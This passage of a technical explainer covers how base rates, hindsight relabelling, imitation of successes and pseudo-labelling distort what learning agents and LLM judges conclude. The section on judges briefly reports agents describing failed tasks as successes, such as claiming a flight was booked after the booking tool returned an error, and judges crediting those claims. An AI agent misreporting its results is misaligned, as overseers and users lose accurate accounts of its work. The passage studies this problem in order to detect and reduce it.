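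Precision varied more between sets of tasks. With the text outline, the same judge had a precision of 63.5% on WebArena, a set of everyday web tasks, and 49.4% on WorkArena++, a set of complex office tasks. According to the experts, the four agents succeeded on 22–55% of the WebArena tasks and 9–18% of the WorkArena++ tasks. The office tasks may also have been harder to judge, but by Bayes' rule, the lower success rate would reduce precision even if they were not.

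The November 2026 test in *To Jev or Not to Jev* lets us calculate the size of this effect. Of its 292 web attempts, 32% had succeeded. Kev-4B, a small model that gives a probability without writing out any reasoning, had a recall of 88% and a precision of 65%, so it was more lenient than the language-model judges in the same test. Its precision corresponds to odds of 0.653 ÷ 0.347 = 1.88, and the prior odds were 0.32 ÷ 0.68 = 0.47. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4, and dividing the recall by this ratio gives a false-positive rate of 22%.

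Now suppose that only 10% of attempts succeed. Among 1,000 attempts, Kev-4B would pass 88 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 900 failures. Its precision would be 88 ÷ 286, or 31%. The agent would also appear to succeed on 29% of its attempts, nearly three times the true rate. The same calculation for two other models of this type shows that stricter judges hold up better, though they also lose precision:

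| Judge | Recall in the test | Precision if 50% succeed | If 32% succeed, as in the test | If 10% succeed | If 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 88% | 80% | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 71% | 88% | 77% | 45% | 7% |
| Jev 1.14 | 53% | 94% | 88% | 62% | 13% |

These projections assume that each judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same when the agent changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this, citing an analysis of the *AgentRewardBench* verdicts in which one judge's recall fell from 84% on the shortest third of attempts to 18% on the longest third. An agent that rarely succeeds may also produce longer attempts, so Kev-4B's real precision could be well above or below 31%.

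Ameur and colleagues also tested correcting every agent's success rate with the same two error rates. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and the method never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions. Having people check a random sample of each agent's attempts reduced the largest average error to less than 0.3 points.

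A judge can have high recall and still provide almost no information. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge checked 207 cases from agents' work for policy violations. Human annotators found violations in 20% of the cases, while the judge flagged 77%. Its recall was 90% and its precision 24%. A flag therefore raised the probability of a violation only from 20% to 24%, and flagging every case would have given 100% recall and 20% precision.

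Better-designed judges make far fewer false passes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that writes a list of criteria from the task before it is given the attempt, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. Its false-positive rate was 1–8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. When successes are rare, even the difference between 1% and 8% has a large effect on precision. If 10% of attempts succeed and the judge's recall is 80%, precision is 90% at the lower rate and 53% at the higher one. A false-positive rate of 45% would give a precision of 16%.

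Software that can inspect the result directly may do better than a judge that reads the record. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that checked the application's state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language-model judge agreed on 95.

### Judges that believe the agent's account

Many false passes occur because the agent describes a failure as a success. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (August 2026) tried to reduce this over-crediting by improving the judge's written instructions in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They showed a language model the attempts that the judge got wrong, along with the true outcomes, and asked it to revise the instructions. In one case, the original judge had accepted an agent's claim that it had booked a flight, although the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount. The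 judge with the revised instructions rejected the attempt.

On 62 test attempts at customer-service tasks, of which 10 had succeeded, revising the judge's instructions reduced the number of failed attempts it passed from 9 to 6. This is a reduction of one third and rests on three attempts, although the paper describes it as about half as many. With either set of instructions, the judge passed only two of the ten successes. Its precision was therefore 2 in 11 with the original instructions and 2 in 8 with the revised ones, and an agent that trained on either set of passes would learn mostly from failures. This problem is hard to see from the revised judge's overall accuracy, which was 77%. Failing every attempt would have given an accuracy of 84%.

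Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, examined what a judge misses when its target is a fault and it sees only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi copied correct runs by a simulated customer-service agent and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the judge received exactly the same text for these runs as for the correct ones. It flagged 34–76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the correct runs equally often, so its recall on these faults measured only how often it flagged ordinary replies.

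When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. In another set of runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply. The model caught one of these promises every time, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

Three quarters of the runs in this test had faults, so its precision figures would not apply to ordinary use. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs had faults, the judge that saw only the reply would have 9% precision. The step-checking judge would have 100% precision at the observed rates. But zero false alarms in 100 correct runs is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%, which would lower its precision to 55%.

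Rarer targets require longer tests. If a pump detector has 90% recall and the base rate is 1%, precision stays above 50% only if the false-positive rate is below 0.9%. Establishing that by the same standard of evidence would require testing the detector on about 400 healthy readings without a false alarm.

### When the base rate does not matter

An agent can ignore the base rate if it only needs to rank cases. Correcting for the base rate multiplies all the odds by the same number, so their order doesn't change. If a mechanic has time to inspect ten readings a week, the ten with the highest scores are the same before and after the correction. The same holds when a judge chooses the best of several attempts at one task.

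Ranking cases by their uncorrected scores is reliable only when the cases share a base rate. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data scores a reading from one pump at 95% and a reading from a second pump at 90%. If the base rate of warning signs is 1% at the first pump and 5% at the second, the corrected probabilities are 16% and 32%, so the mechanic should inspect the second pump first.

An agent can also rank cases well and still have low precision among those it accepts. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Kev-4B scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time, compared with 87–93% for the language-model judges. Its precision was low largely because its threshold was lenient, but raising the threshold to match one judge's 82% precision reduced its recall from 88% to 29%.

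An engineer can also choose the alarm threshold on fresh data with the true mix of cases instead of correcting the probabilities, with the same effect. As with the heavy-load alarms, the agent may do best to act on every flag, even though 85% are false, if inspections are cheap enough compared with failures.

Very strong evidence can also make the base rate unimportant. If the detector flagged only one healthy reading in 100,000, its likelihood ratio would be 90,000, and a flagged reading would have a 99.9% chance of being a real warning sign even at a base rate of 1%.

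## What goes wrong when a failed attempt is relabelled as a success at something else?

An agent that rarely succeeds wastes most of its experience if it discards its failures. Hindsight relabelling keeps the failures by changing their goals, as with the robot that ended up in the wrong corner of a room. For each goal, the agent learns a target category of "actions that lead to this goal". Each relabelled example is accurate, since the agent did reach the new goal. But the agent picks that goal after it knows where the attempt ended, so the examples can make an unlikely result look dependable.

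### How hindsight experience replay works

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of this relabelling, HER, for tasks that give useful feedback only when the agent reaches its goal. In its simplest example, the agent tries to turn one row of zeros and ones into a target row by flipping one digit per step, and loses a point for every step at which the two rows differ. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible rows. An agent that begins by flipping digits at random will almost never hit the target, so nearly every attempt earns the same score and the agent can't tell a good flip from a bad one.

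With HER, the agent learns a goal-conditioned value function, Q(s, a, g). This estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then does its best to reach goal g. Since each step away from the goal costs a point, a value close to zero means that the agent expects to arrive soon. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent receives a goal and makes an attempt. It saves every step in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, as a state, goal, action, reward and next state.
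2. For each saved step, it picks k states that it reached later in the same attempt. It saves k copies of the step with those states as the goals, and recomputes the rewards.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and moves each Q(s, a, g) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g). This is the reward for the step plus the value of the best action in the next state s′, with a discount γ for delay.

Every attempt now contains some successes, because any state the agent reached can be treated as its goal. Step 3 then carries that information back to the earlier actions.

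Performance was best when k, the number of relabelled copies stored for each original, was 4 or 8. Above 8 it fell, because too few examples kept their original goals. With k = 4, 80% of the goals in the buffer are replacements. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) gives the same figure for the most widely cited form of the method.

With HER, a standard learning algorithm solved the digit-flipping task for rows of up to 50 digits, compared with 13 without it. On three simulated tasks for a robot arm (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and lifting a box to a point in the air), another standard algorithm failed completely without HER and succeeded almost every time with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried the usual remedy for scarce feedback, rewarding the arm for getting closer to the goal. None of the rewards they tried enabled the robot-arm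 algorithm to solve any of the three tasks, with or without HER.

### How relabelling hides bad luck

Andrychowicz and colleagues argued that the agent can replay an attempt with any goal, because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. This holds for a goal chosen without looking at the result, but HER takes its new goals from the states that followed, which depend on how the world responded. If the agent ended up in a state by luck, that state becomes the new goal.

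Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, made the error obvious by adding one action to an ordinary environment. The action sends the agent to a random location and freezes it there permanently, so it is a very poor way to reach any particular location.

Suppose there are 100 locations, and the agent takes this jump 10,000 times with its goals spread evenly among them. It aims for location 37 in about 100 of these jumps and lands there in one of them. About 100 of the 10,000 jumps end at location 37, whatever the agent was aiming for. With four relabelled copies of each, the buffer gains 400 examples in which the jump led straight to location 37. This makes 401 of the 500 examples for that goal successes, so the jump appears to work 80% of the time when the true rate is 1%.

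Blier and Ollivier proved that if HER's estimates of this action's value converge, they end up too high for every goal and every state in which the agent can still move. In their experiments, the agent learned to jump every time.

They also proved that HER is unbiased in a deterministic world, where a state and an action fully determine the next state, provided the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. An action that led to a goal once will then do so every time, so relabelling doesn't leave out any unlucky outcomes. Many simulated robot tasks are of this kind, which helps explain why HER did so well on them.

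This second proof covers updates that look one step ahead. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* points out that a relabelled attempt is off-policy, because the agent chose its actions for the old goal and might have chosen others for the new one. When an update adds up the rewards of several recorded steps, the value it gives an early action therefore depends on later actions that the agent would no longer take. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) studies this separate bias in deterministic worlds.

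### The short path and the missing breakdowns

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) tested HER on a small grid with two routes to a goal. The short route crosses a square that has a 75% chance of disabling the robot, and the long route is safe. The robot learned that the long route was better when it was trained without relabelling, but when trained with HER it took the short route and reached the goal less often.

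In 100 attempts to cross the dangerous square, the robot survives 25 times and can go on to the goal, so relabelling can turn these attempts into examples for that goal. In the other 75 it breaks down and stays on the square. Relabelling turns these into successful trips to the square, so none of them appears as a relabelled example for the goal. If 80% of the examples for the goal are relabelled and 20% are original, the crossing appears safe 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 25% = 85% of the time.

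Schramm and colleagues derived the size of this distortion from Bayes' rule. Leaving out the terms for the time remaining and the original goal, it is

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × [P(g | s′) ÷ P(g | s, a)]

The left side is how often the next state s′ appears among the examples relabelled with goal g, and P(s′ | s, a) is how often it really happens. P(g | s′) is the chance that relabelling picks g once the agent is in s′, and P(g | s, a) is that chance before the next state is known. Suppose 25% of crossings are safe, and relabelling picks g 10% of the time after a safe crossing and never after a breakdown. Before the crossing, the chance is 0.25 × 10% = 2.5%. For a safe crossing, the bracket is 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4, which raises its frequency from 25% to 100%. For a breakdown, the bracket is 0. In a deterministic world only one next state is possible, so the two chances are equal and the bracket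 is 1.

The obvious correction is to divide by the bracket, which gives each safe crossing a weight of 0.25. But no weight can restore the breakdowns, because the relabelled examples contain none. USHER therefore mixes in a share α of goals drawn at random, without regard to what happened next. Breakdowns do appear with these goals. Each example then gets the weight

W = P(g | s, a) ÷ [α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s′)]

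With equal numbers of random and relabelled goals, the weights restore the true frequencies exactly:

| Next state | With random goals | With relabelled goals | In the mixture | Weight | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing | 25% | 100% | 62.5% | 0.4 | 25% |
| Breakdown | 75% | 0% | 37.5% | 2 | 75% |

The agent does not know these probabilities, so USHER trains a second output of its neural network to estimate them. The weights can also make learning noisy. If only 1% of the goals are random, each breakdown gets a weight of 100, and a few examples can dominate a batch. Schramm and colleagues therefore limited the weights used for the value estimates, and generally got the best performance by keeping them between about 0.77 and 1.3. This makes learning steadier but leaves some of the bias in place.

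USHER outperformed HER on the tasks that involved chance. At a simulated traffic light, the robot trained with HER learned to run the red light, while the one trained with USHER learned to wait. A simulated robot throwing a ball with a 50% chance of wind succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. In simulation, a wheeled robot whose shorter route was sometimes blocked succeeded nearly 100% of the time with USHER and about 50% with HER. The physical robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with USHER and 4 of 10 with HER, but that is too few trials to tell much. The two methods performed equally well on the deterministic robot-arm tasks, where there was no bias to remove.

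The correction needs about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations per update. Its proof also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption failed for the throwing robot, because the wind stayed the same throughout an attempt and the robot could not observe it. USHER then underestimated its own success. A pump agent would often have the same problem, since a worn bearing can affect every later reading without the wear itself being measured.

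### Other corrections

Blier and Ollivier proposed δ-DQN, which avoids relabelling. Each update raises the value of the state and action for the goal the agent has just achieved, and adjusts their value for a second goal drawn independently of the attempt. The update is unbiased even when outcomes depend partly on chance, but it is noisier than HER's and less efficient in deterministic worlds. In the *USHER* experiments, this noise caused a version of δ-DQN to struggle on the random-jump task.

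Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, instead blamed the assumption that the agent would have taken the same action if it had been pursuing the new goal, which is often unlikely. They compensated by giving relabelled examples higher rewards than real ones, which sped up learning on two simulated robot-arm tasks. But this would worsen errors caused by luck. In the random-jump world, nearly all the misleading successes are relabelled ones, so raising their rewards would make the jump look even better.

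Another method, Bias-Corrected HER, weights the relabelled examples, but Schramm and colleagues believe its derivation is wrong. The derivation assumes that the next state is independent of the goal, and HER breaks that assumption by choosing the goal from the states that followed.

### Imitating relabelled attempts

Some methods drop the value function and train the agent to copy its relabelled attempts. Given a state and a goal it later reached, the agent learns to predict the action it took. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) call this outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. It is popular because it is as simple to run as ordinary training on labelled examples.

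With enough data, the trained agent chooses each action as often as that action appears among the examples for the goal. If β(a | s) is the behaviour policy, the probability that the agent took action a in state s while collecting the data, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, g) = P(g | s, a) × β(a | s) ÷ P(g | s)

The last term is the same for every action, so the learned policy takes each action with probability proportional to how well it works multiplied by how often the agent used to take it.

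Suppose the pump agent's goal is to clear a blocked line. Flushing the line works 90% of the time and restarting the pump works 10% of the time, but the agent flushed in only 50 of its 1,000 past attempts.

| Action | Past attempts | Successes | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush the line | 50 | 45 | 32% |
| Restart the pump | 950 | 95 | 68% |

An agent that imitates its successes will restart the pump 68% of the time, although flushing is nine times as effective. Every label is correct, and collecting more data in the same way would not change the result. The agent has learned which action most often preceded success rather than which is most likely to produce it. The behaviour policy acts as a base rate, and here it chose restarting so often that most successes followed a restart, despite flushing's greater effectiveness.

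Imitation still raises the agent's success rate from 14% to 36%. If the agent then collects new attempts at the same task and imitates those, each further round multiplies the odds of flushing by nine again, so it flushes 81% of the time after the second round and 97% after the third. This takes longer if the good action was rarer at the start. If the agent had flushed in only 0.5% of its attempts, one round of imitation would raise that to 4%.

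HER's error is different, as the two routes across the grid show. If the robot tried each route equally often, the short route would produce 25 arrivals for every 100 from the safe one. A robot trained to imitate those arrivals would choose the safe route 80% of the time, because breakdowns leave fewer examples of the short route reaching the goal. HER's value estimate misses the breakdowns because it is calculated for each action separately, based on what followed. Imitation compares the actions with one another, but it can't distinguish an action that works from one that the agent took often.

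The agent restarted the pump 855 times without clearing the line, and its records of those attempts are evidence against the habit. Relabelling turns them into successful examples of reaching a state in which the line is still blocked, so they don't count against restarting. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies this as the central limitation of imitating relabelled attempts, and proposes a method that also learns from the original goals the agent missed. The amount of data may matter. Eysenbach and colleagues treated some outcomes as failures for every goal, instead of as successes at something, and found that this hurt when data were scarce and helped when they were plentiful.

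### When attempts at different goals are mixed

Repeated imitation fixed the pump agent's habit because all its attempts had the same goal. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that an agent with several goals can get worse. They split each round of imitation into two steps. In the averaging step, the agent pools its attempts at all its goals, which replaces its separate policies with their average:

β(a | s) = Σ β(a | s, g) × P(g | s)

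Here P(g | s) is the share of visits to state s in which the agent was pursuing goal g. In the improvement step, the agent favours the actions that tend to reach the goal in question:

new policy(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) × β(a | s)

The improvement step always helps, but it starts from the average, which may be worse than the policy the agent already had.

For example, a robot delivers parcels to a left door and a right door through a crowded building. Corridor A leads it to the left door 60% of the time and to the right door 40% of the time, and corridor B does the reverse. The robot already takes the better corridor for each door 90% of the time, so 58% of its deliveries succeed. It then pools its attempts, half of which went through each corridor, and relabels each one with the door it reached. Of the attempts that ended at the left door, 60% went through corridor A, so the robot learns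 to take A for the left door only 60% of the time. Its success rate falls to 52% and stays there in further rounds.

The paper's main example, with two goals and a continuous range of actions, shows a loss of about 13%. Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that in some environments the agent gets worse with every round. The error comes from pooling attempts at different goals, so neither a larger model nor unlimited data would remove it. It is worst when different goals require different actions in the same state, and it disappears if attempts at different goals never visit the same states. In one navigation test, the agent received one goal nine times as often as another. Imitation learned a near-optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because most of the pooled attempts headed toward the common goal.

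Their repair is to learn a second policy, π_N(a | s), which predicts the agent's action without being told the goal. This is an estimate of the average. Dividing by it leaves only the evidence about what works, which the agent applies to its old policy for that goal:

repaired policy(a | s, g) ∝ [π(a | s, g) ÷ π_N(a | s)] × β(a | s, g)

For the left door, the bracket is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for corridor A and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for corridor B. Multiplying these by the old 90% and 10% and rescaling gives 93% for corridor A, so the robot improves. The full proof also requires the agent to discard relabelled attempts that its policy for the new goal was unlikely to produce, though the researchers found this unnecessary in practice.

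The repair improved results on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks by a median of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the training data, and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. Records from a working machine are seldom uniform, since operators ask for some things far more often than others and have habitual ways of doing them.

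*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact imitation of successes can't lower an agent's success rate. The results above don't contradict this, because Russo assumes one fixed definition of success and compares the new policy with the one that collected all the data. The proof doesn't cover the delivery robot, whose data came from two policies with different goals. For a single decision, the proof also shows that the relative gain in success rate equals the variance of the actions' success rates, weighted by how often the agent took each action, divided by the square of the average success rate. For the blocked line, the gain is 155%, a rise from 14% to 36%. When two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent uses them equally, the gain is only 0.01%.

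### Dividing by the behaviour policy

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of that name, also removes the old habit by division. It compares how likely an action was, given what happened later, with how likely the behaviour policy was to choose it anyway:

P(a | s, outcome) ÷ β(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) ÷ P(outcome | s)

A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the outcome, a higher ratio means it made the outcome more likely, and a lower ratio means it made the outcome less likely. For the blocked line, the ratio is 32% ÷ 5% = 6.4 for flushing and 68% ÷ 95% = 0.71 for restarting. Multiplying each ratio by the overall success rate of 14% recovers the true success rates of 90% and 10%.

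Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that an agent can calculate the value of any action by multiplying each later reward by the ratio for the state that produced it. A reward that the choice of action did not affect gets a ratio of 1 for every action, so it doesn't change how the actions compare. This is useful when an attempt's rewards depend heavily on luck that the action did not influence.

The ratio is only as accurate as the two estimates it is calculated from. If the agent flushed the line once and it happened to work, the ratio implies that flushing always works. When an action is rare, the denominator is small, so a small error in estimating how often the agent took it changes the ratio a lot.

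Language-model agents add another difficulty because each action is a passage of text, and the number of possible passages is enormous. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the model to score its own past actions. They put the successful final state into the prompt and measure the probability the model then assigns to each action. They divide each action's score by the average score of all the actions in the attempt, rather than by the action's probability without the final state in the prompt.

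This substitute can reward an action for being routine. Suppose the model gives "read the pressure gauge" a score of 0.9 whether or not it knows that the repair succeeded. The true ratio is 1, so the action deserves no special credit. But if the average score in the attempt is 0.6, the method gives the action a ratio of 1.5. The method still outperformed GRPO, a standard method that gives every action in an attempt the same credit. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, it had a success rate of 73.8% on a simulated shopping site, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, and 91.4% on simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6%.

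*RELACE* (2026) stays closer to the original formula. It scores the same action twice with the same frozen model, once with the final observation in the prompt and once without, in both failed and successful attempts. The ratio of the two scores would be 1 for the gauge reading. But both methods rely on the model's estimate of how actions and outcomes are connected. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from an action's real contribution.

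### When a high score is mostly luck

Return-conditioned models also learn by imitation, using the score that followed each action as a label. The best-known is the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to predict an agent's actions from the situation and the total reward, or return, that followed. An operator then specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that usually came before one.

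Suppose the pump earns $800 a day at normal speed. At maximum speed, it earns $1,000 on 30% of days and overheats and earns nothing on the rest, so the average is $300. The agent has tried both speeds equally often. If the operator asks for $1,000, the model always chooses maximum speed, because every $1,000 day in the records was at that speed. It has correctly learned what happened on the best days, but it can't control whether the pump will overheat the next time it runs at maximum speed.

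*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem that, where chance matters, asking for a high return selects actions that can return a lot instead of actions that return a lot on average. Setting a minimum score for success has the same weakness, and the result depends on where the minimum is set.

| Which days the agent imitates | Share at normal speed | Average earnings afterwards |
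|---|---|---|
| All days | 50% | $550 |
| Days in proportion to their earnings | 73% | $664 |
| Days that earned at least $700 | 77% | $685 |
| Days that earned at least $900 | 0% | $300 |

Russo proved that imitation can't reduce the average if days are chosen in proportion to their earnings, so this is the safe option. A moderate threshold does slightly better here, since normal speed always passes it and maximum speed usually doesn't. Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions. One action reliably scored about 0.9, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 with frequent extreme scores. Moderately high thresholds selected the reliable action, but very high ones selected the volatile actions and made the agent worse than before.

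Dividing by the behaviour policy would not fix the $900 threshold. The agent used both speeds equally often, so the division would not change how they compare, and maximum speed is the only way to earn $900. The mistake is in the definition of success, which ignores the days when the pump earned nothing. Hindsight credit assignment avoids this mistake if the agent counts every day's earnings, because the weighted rewards then add up to $800 for normal speed and $300 for maximum speed.

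A more direct way to separate luck from skill is to repeat the attempt with the same luck and a different decision. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, do this for language models that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grader always respond in the same way, so the only randomness comes from the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. The researchers change one decision, reuse the random numbers for everything after it, and compare the two results. When they used fresh random numbers instead, a decision got credit of the wrong sign 21.7% of the time, so training would discourage a good choice or encourage a bad one. Reusing the numbers cut this to 6.9%. The pump agent could use this method in a simulator, but not on a real pump, where it can't repeat an attempt under the same past conditions.

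## How do a model's own labels confirm its mistakes?

Hindsight relabelling uses a known outcome, but an agent often has records without one. Suppose the maintenance agent also receives readings from a second pump whose failures nobody logs. The agent can use its own detector to assign pseudo-labels to these readings and retrain on them, but the detector's mistakes can start a confirmation loop, in which retraining on wrong labels reinforces the mistakes that produced them.

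### How a guess becomes a certainty

A classifier usually learns by minimising cross-entropy loss. For a single example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. In pseudo-labelling, the model supplies both the probability and the label. If the detector gives a reading a 70% chance of being a warning sign, the agent labels it "warning sign", which treats the 70% as 100%. Training then lowers the loss, −log 0.7, by raising the probability.

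The model computes p from a score z, with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and each training step raises z in proportion to 1 − p. With a step size of 1, two steps raise the probability from 70% to 76% and then to 80%. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the reading is a warning sign. The scores of similar readings also rise, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

The model changes only because the agent rounds its 70% prediction to a hard label. If the agent kept 70% as a soft label, the gap between label and prediction would be 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and training on that label would not change the model.

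In an early demonstration of the damage, described in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with true labels for only 4,000 of them. Their basic method used soft labels, which give a probability for each class, and updated them after each pass through the data. But it also pushed each prediction towards one class. The network came to fit its own predictions closely, and it misclassified 11.4% of the validation images.

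The researchers then added mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images. A blend of 60% cat and 40% dog gets a label in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. The error fell to 7.2%, but with only 500 true labels it was still 32.1%. At that level, a training batch of 100 images contained about one true label, so the network was learning almost entirely from its own labels. Arazo and colleagues therefore put a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch.

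Their method had another safeguard that would not suit the pump agent. Early in training, a network can reduce its error by giving every image the same label. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the network when its average prediction moved away from an equal split between the classes. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so the penalty did no harm. For a pump with a 1% base rate, it would push the predicted share of warning signs towards 50%.

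### What gets past a confidence threshold

A common defence against wrong pseudo-labels is to train only on predictions above a confidence threshold, often 95%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, write the loss on the unlabelled examples as

L = (1 ÷ B) × Σ mⱼ × CE(f(uⱼ), ỹⱼ)

Here B is the number of unlabelled examples in the batch, f(uⱼ) is the model's prediction for example j, ỹⱼ is its pseudo-label, and CE is the cross-entropy between the two. The factor mⱼ is 1 if the prediction passes the threshold and 0 otherwise.

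The threshold removes many wrong labels, but it also changes which kinds of example the model trains on. Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) measured this in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, using 10,000 training photographs of the sky in seven groups. They trained a classifier on a small labelled share, let it label the rest, and kept the predictions with at least 95% confidence. The dataset had true labels for every image, so they could check the labels that the threshold accepted.

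On average, 95–98% of the accepted labels were correct, depending on how many true labels the classifier had started with. But with 100 true labels, the threshold accepted 72% of the clear skies and only 4% of the skies with mixed cloud, so mixed cloud fell from 3.5% of the images to about 0.4% of the accepted ones. Even with 3,999 true labels, the threshold accepted 94% of the remaining clear skies and 23% of the mixed ones. A model that trains on this selection sees many more examples of what it already recognises, while its rarest class makes up an even smaller share of its training data.

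A confidence threshold at that level also could not remove every error from the accepted set. Starting with 100 true labels, the classifier accepted about 3,400 pseudo-labels, of which 5.4%, or roughly 185, were wrong. These wrong labels outnumbered the true labels it started with. Two-thirds of the images it confidently labelled as mixed cloud belonged to other groups.

To test whether the pseudo-labels helped, Bou Dagher and colleagues trained a second copy of each classifier for the same number of steps on the true labels alone. Compared with this copy, the pseudo-labelled version was on average between 0.65 percentage points less accurate and 0.12 points more accurate. Without the comparison, some of the improvement from extra training would have looked like a benefit of pseudo-labelling. The experiment used one dataset and a frozen image network that was already strong, so pseudo-labels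 may help more when the starting model is weaker.

Jiang and colleagues studied the examples that thresholds discard, which mostly lie near the boundary between classes. The model most needs good labels for these examples, but the ones it generates are poor. The researchers trained a second network to propose better soft labels. It learned from simulated training steps, which tested whether its labels reduced the classifier's error on more reliable data.

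Returning the most useful of these examples to training, with corrected labels, reduced the average error in all 30 tested combinations of method and dataset. The mean reduction was 1.5 percentage points, although some were tiny compared with the variation between runs. Returning the examples with their original pseudo-labels gave worse results than discarding them. The "reliable data" also included the classifier's own high-confidence predictions, so a confident mistake could still influence the corrections.

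### How rounding distorts later estimates

A pseudo-label can also mislead any analysis that uses it. Suppose real warning signs run 10°C hotter than healthy readings, and the detector's probabilities are accurate. Readings with a 60% chance of being real will average 6°C above healthy, and readings with a 40% chance will average 4°C above. If the agent labels the first group "warning sign" and the second "healthy", an analyst who takes the labels as true will conclude that warning signs run only 2°C hotter, one-fifth of the real difference.

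Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derived a formula for this shrinkage in a regression that estimates how an outcome differs between two groups. The estimate from hard labels equals the true effect multiplied by

κ = E[a_hard × a_soft] ÷ E[a_hard²]

a_soft is the part of the classifier's probability that the regression's other variables do not explain, a_hard is the same part of the rounded label, and E means the average. An analyst can calculate κ from unlabelled cases before running the regression. In a simulation with a true effect of 1, rounding the probabilities at 50% gave an average estimate of 0.25, while using them directly gave 1.00.

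Discarding uncertain cases did not reliably solve the problem. When Kurbucz kept only cases with more than 95% confidence either way, an average of 57 out of 3,000 remained, and the mean squared error was 456 times that of the method that used probabilities. At a threshold of 75%, the error was only 1.6 times that of the same method.

The rounding adds little error when the classifier is accurate enough that most probabilities are already near 0 or 1. One test used US census data with 2,000 labelled cases and a true value of 2.02. The hard-label estimate was too low by 0.16, while the estimate that used probabilities was too high by 1.19 because it relied on other quantities that were hard to estimate. An analysis of the 2,000 labelled cases alone did better than either.

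### How a category can swell and then vanish

Rounding can also corrupt the agent's estimate of how common its target is. Suppose each reading has a single score. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 2 for real warning signs and 0 for healthy readings. The agent knows both distributions but not the base rate, which is 1%. It starts with an estimate of 50%, labels a reading as a warning sign if that is more likely than not, and uses the share of readings it labelled as warning signs as its next estimate.

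If the current estimate is π, Bayes' rule gives a reading more than a 50% chance when its score is above

1 + ½ × ln[(1 − π) ÷ π]

With 10,000 readings, of which 100 are real signs, the expected results are:

| Round | Base rate at the start | Score needed | Readings labelled | Real signs among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1,655 | 84 | 5% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 1.81 | 406 | 58 | 14% |
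| 3 | 4.1% | 2.58 | 77 | 28 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3.43 | 11 | 8 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.42 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 94% |

The category starts out more than 16 times too large, and by the fifth round it is practically empty. An engineer who monitored only precision would see an improvement in every round. The category's size is also fairly close to correct after the third round, at 77 readings compared with the true 100, but 49 of those readings are healthy and the agent has missed 72 of the real signs.

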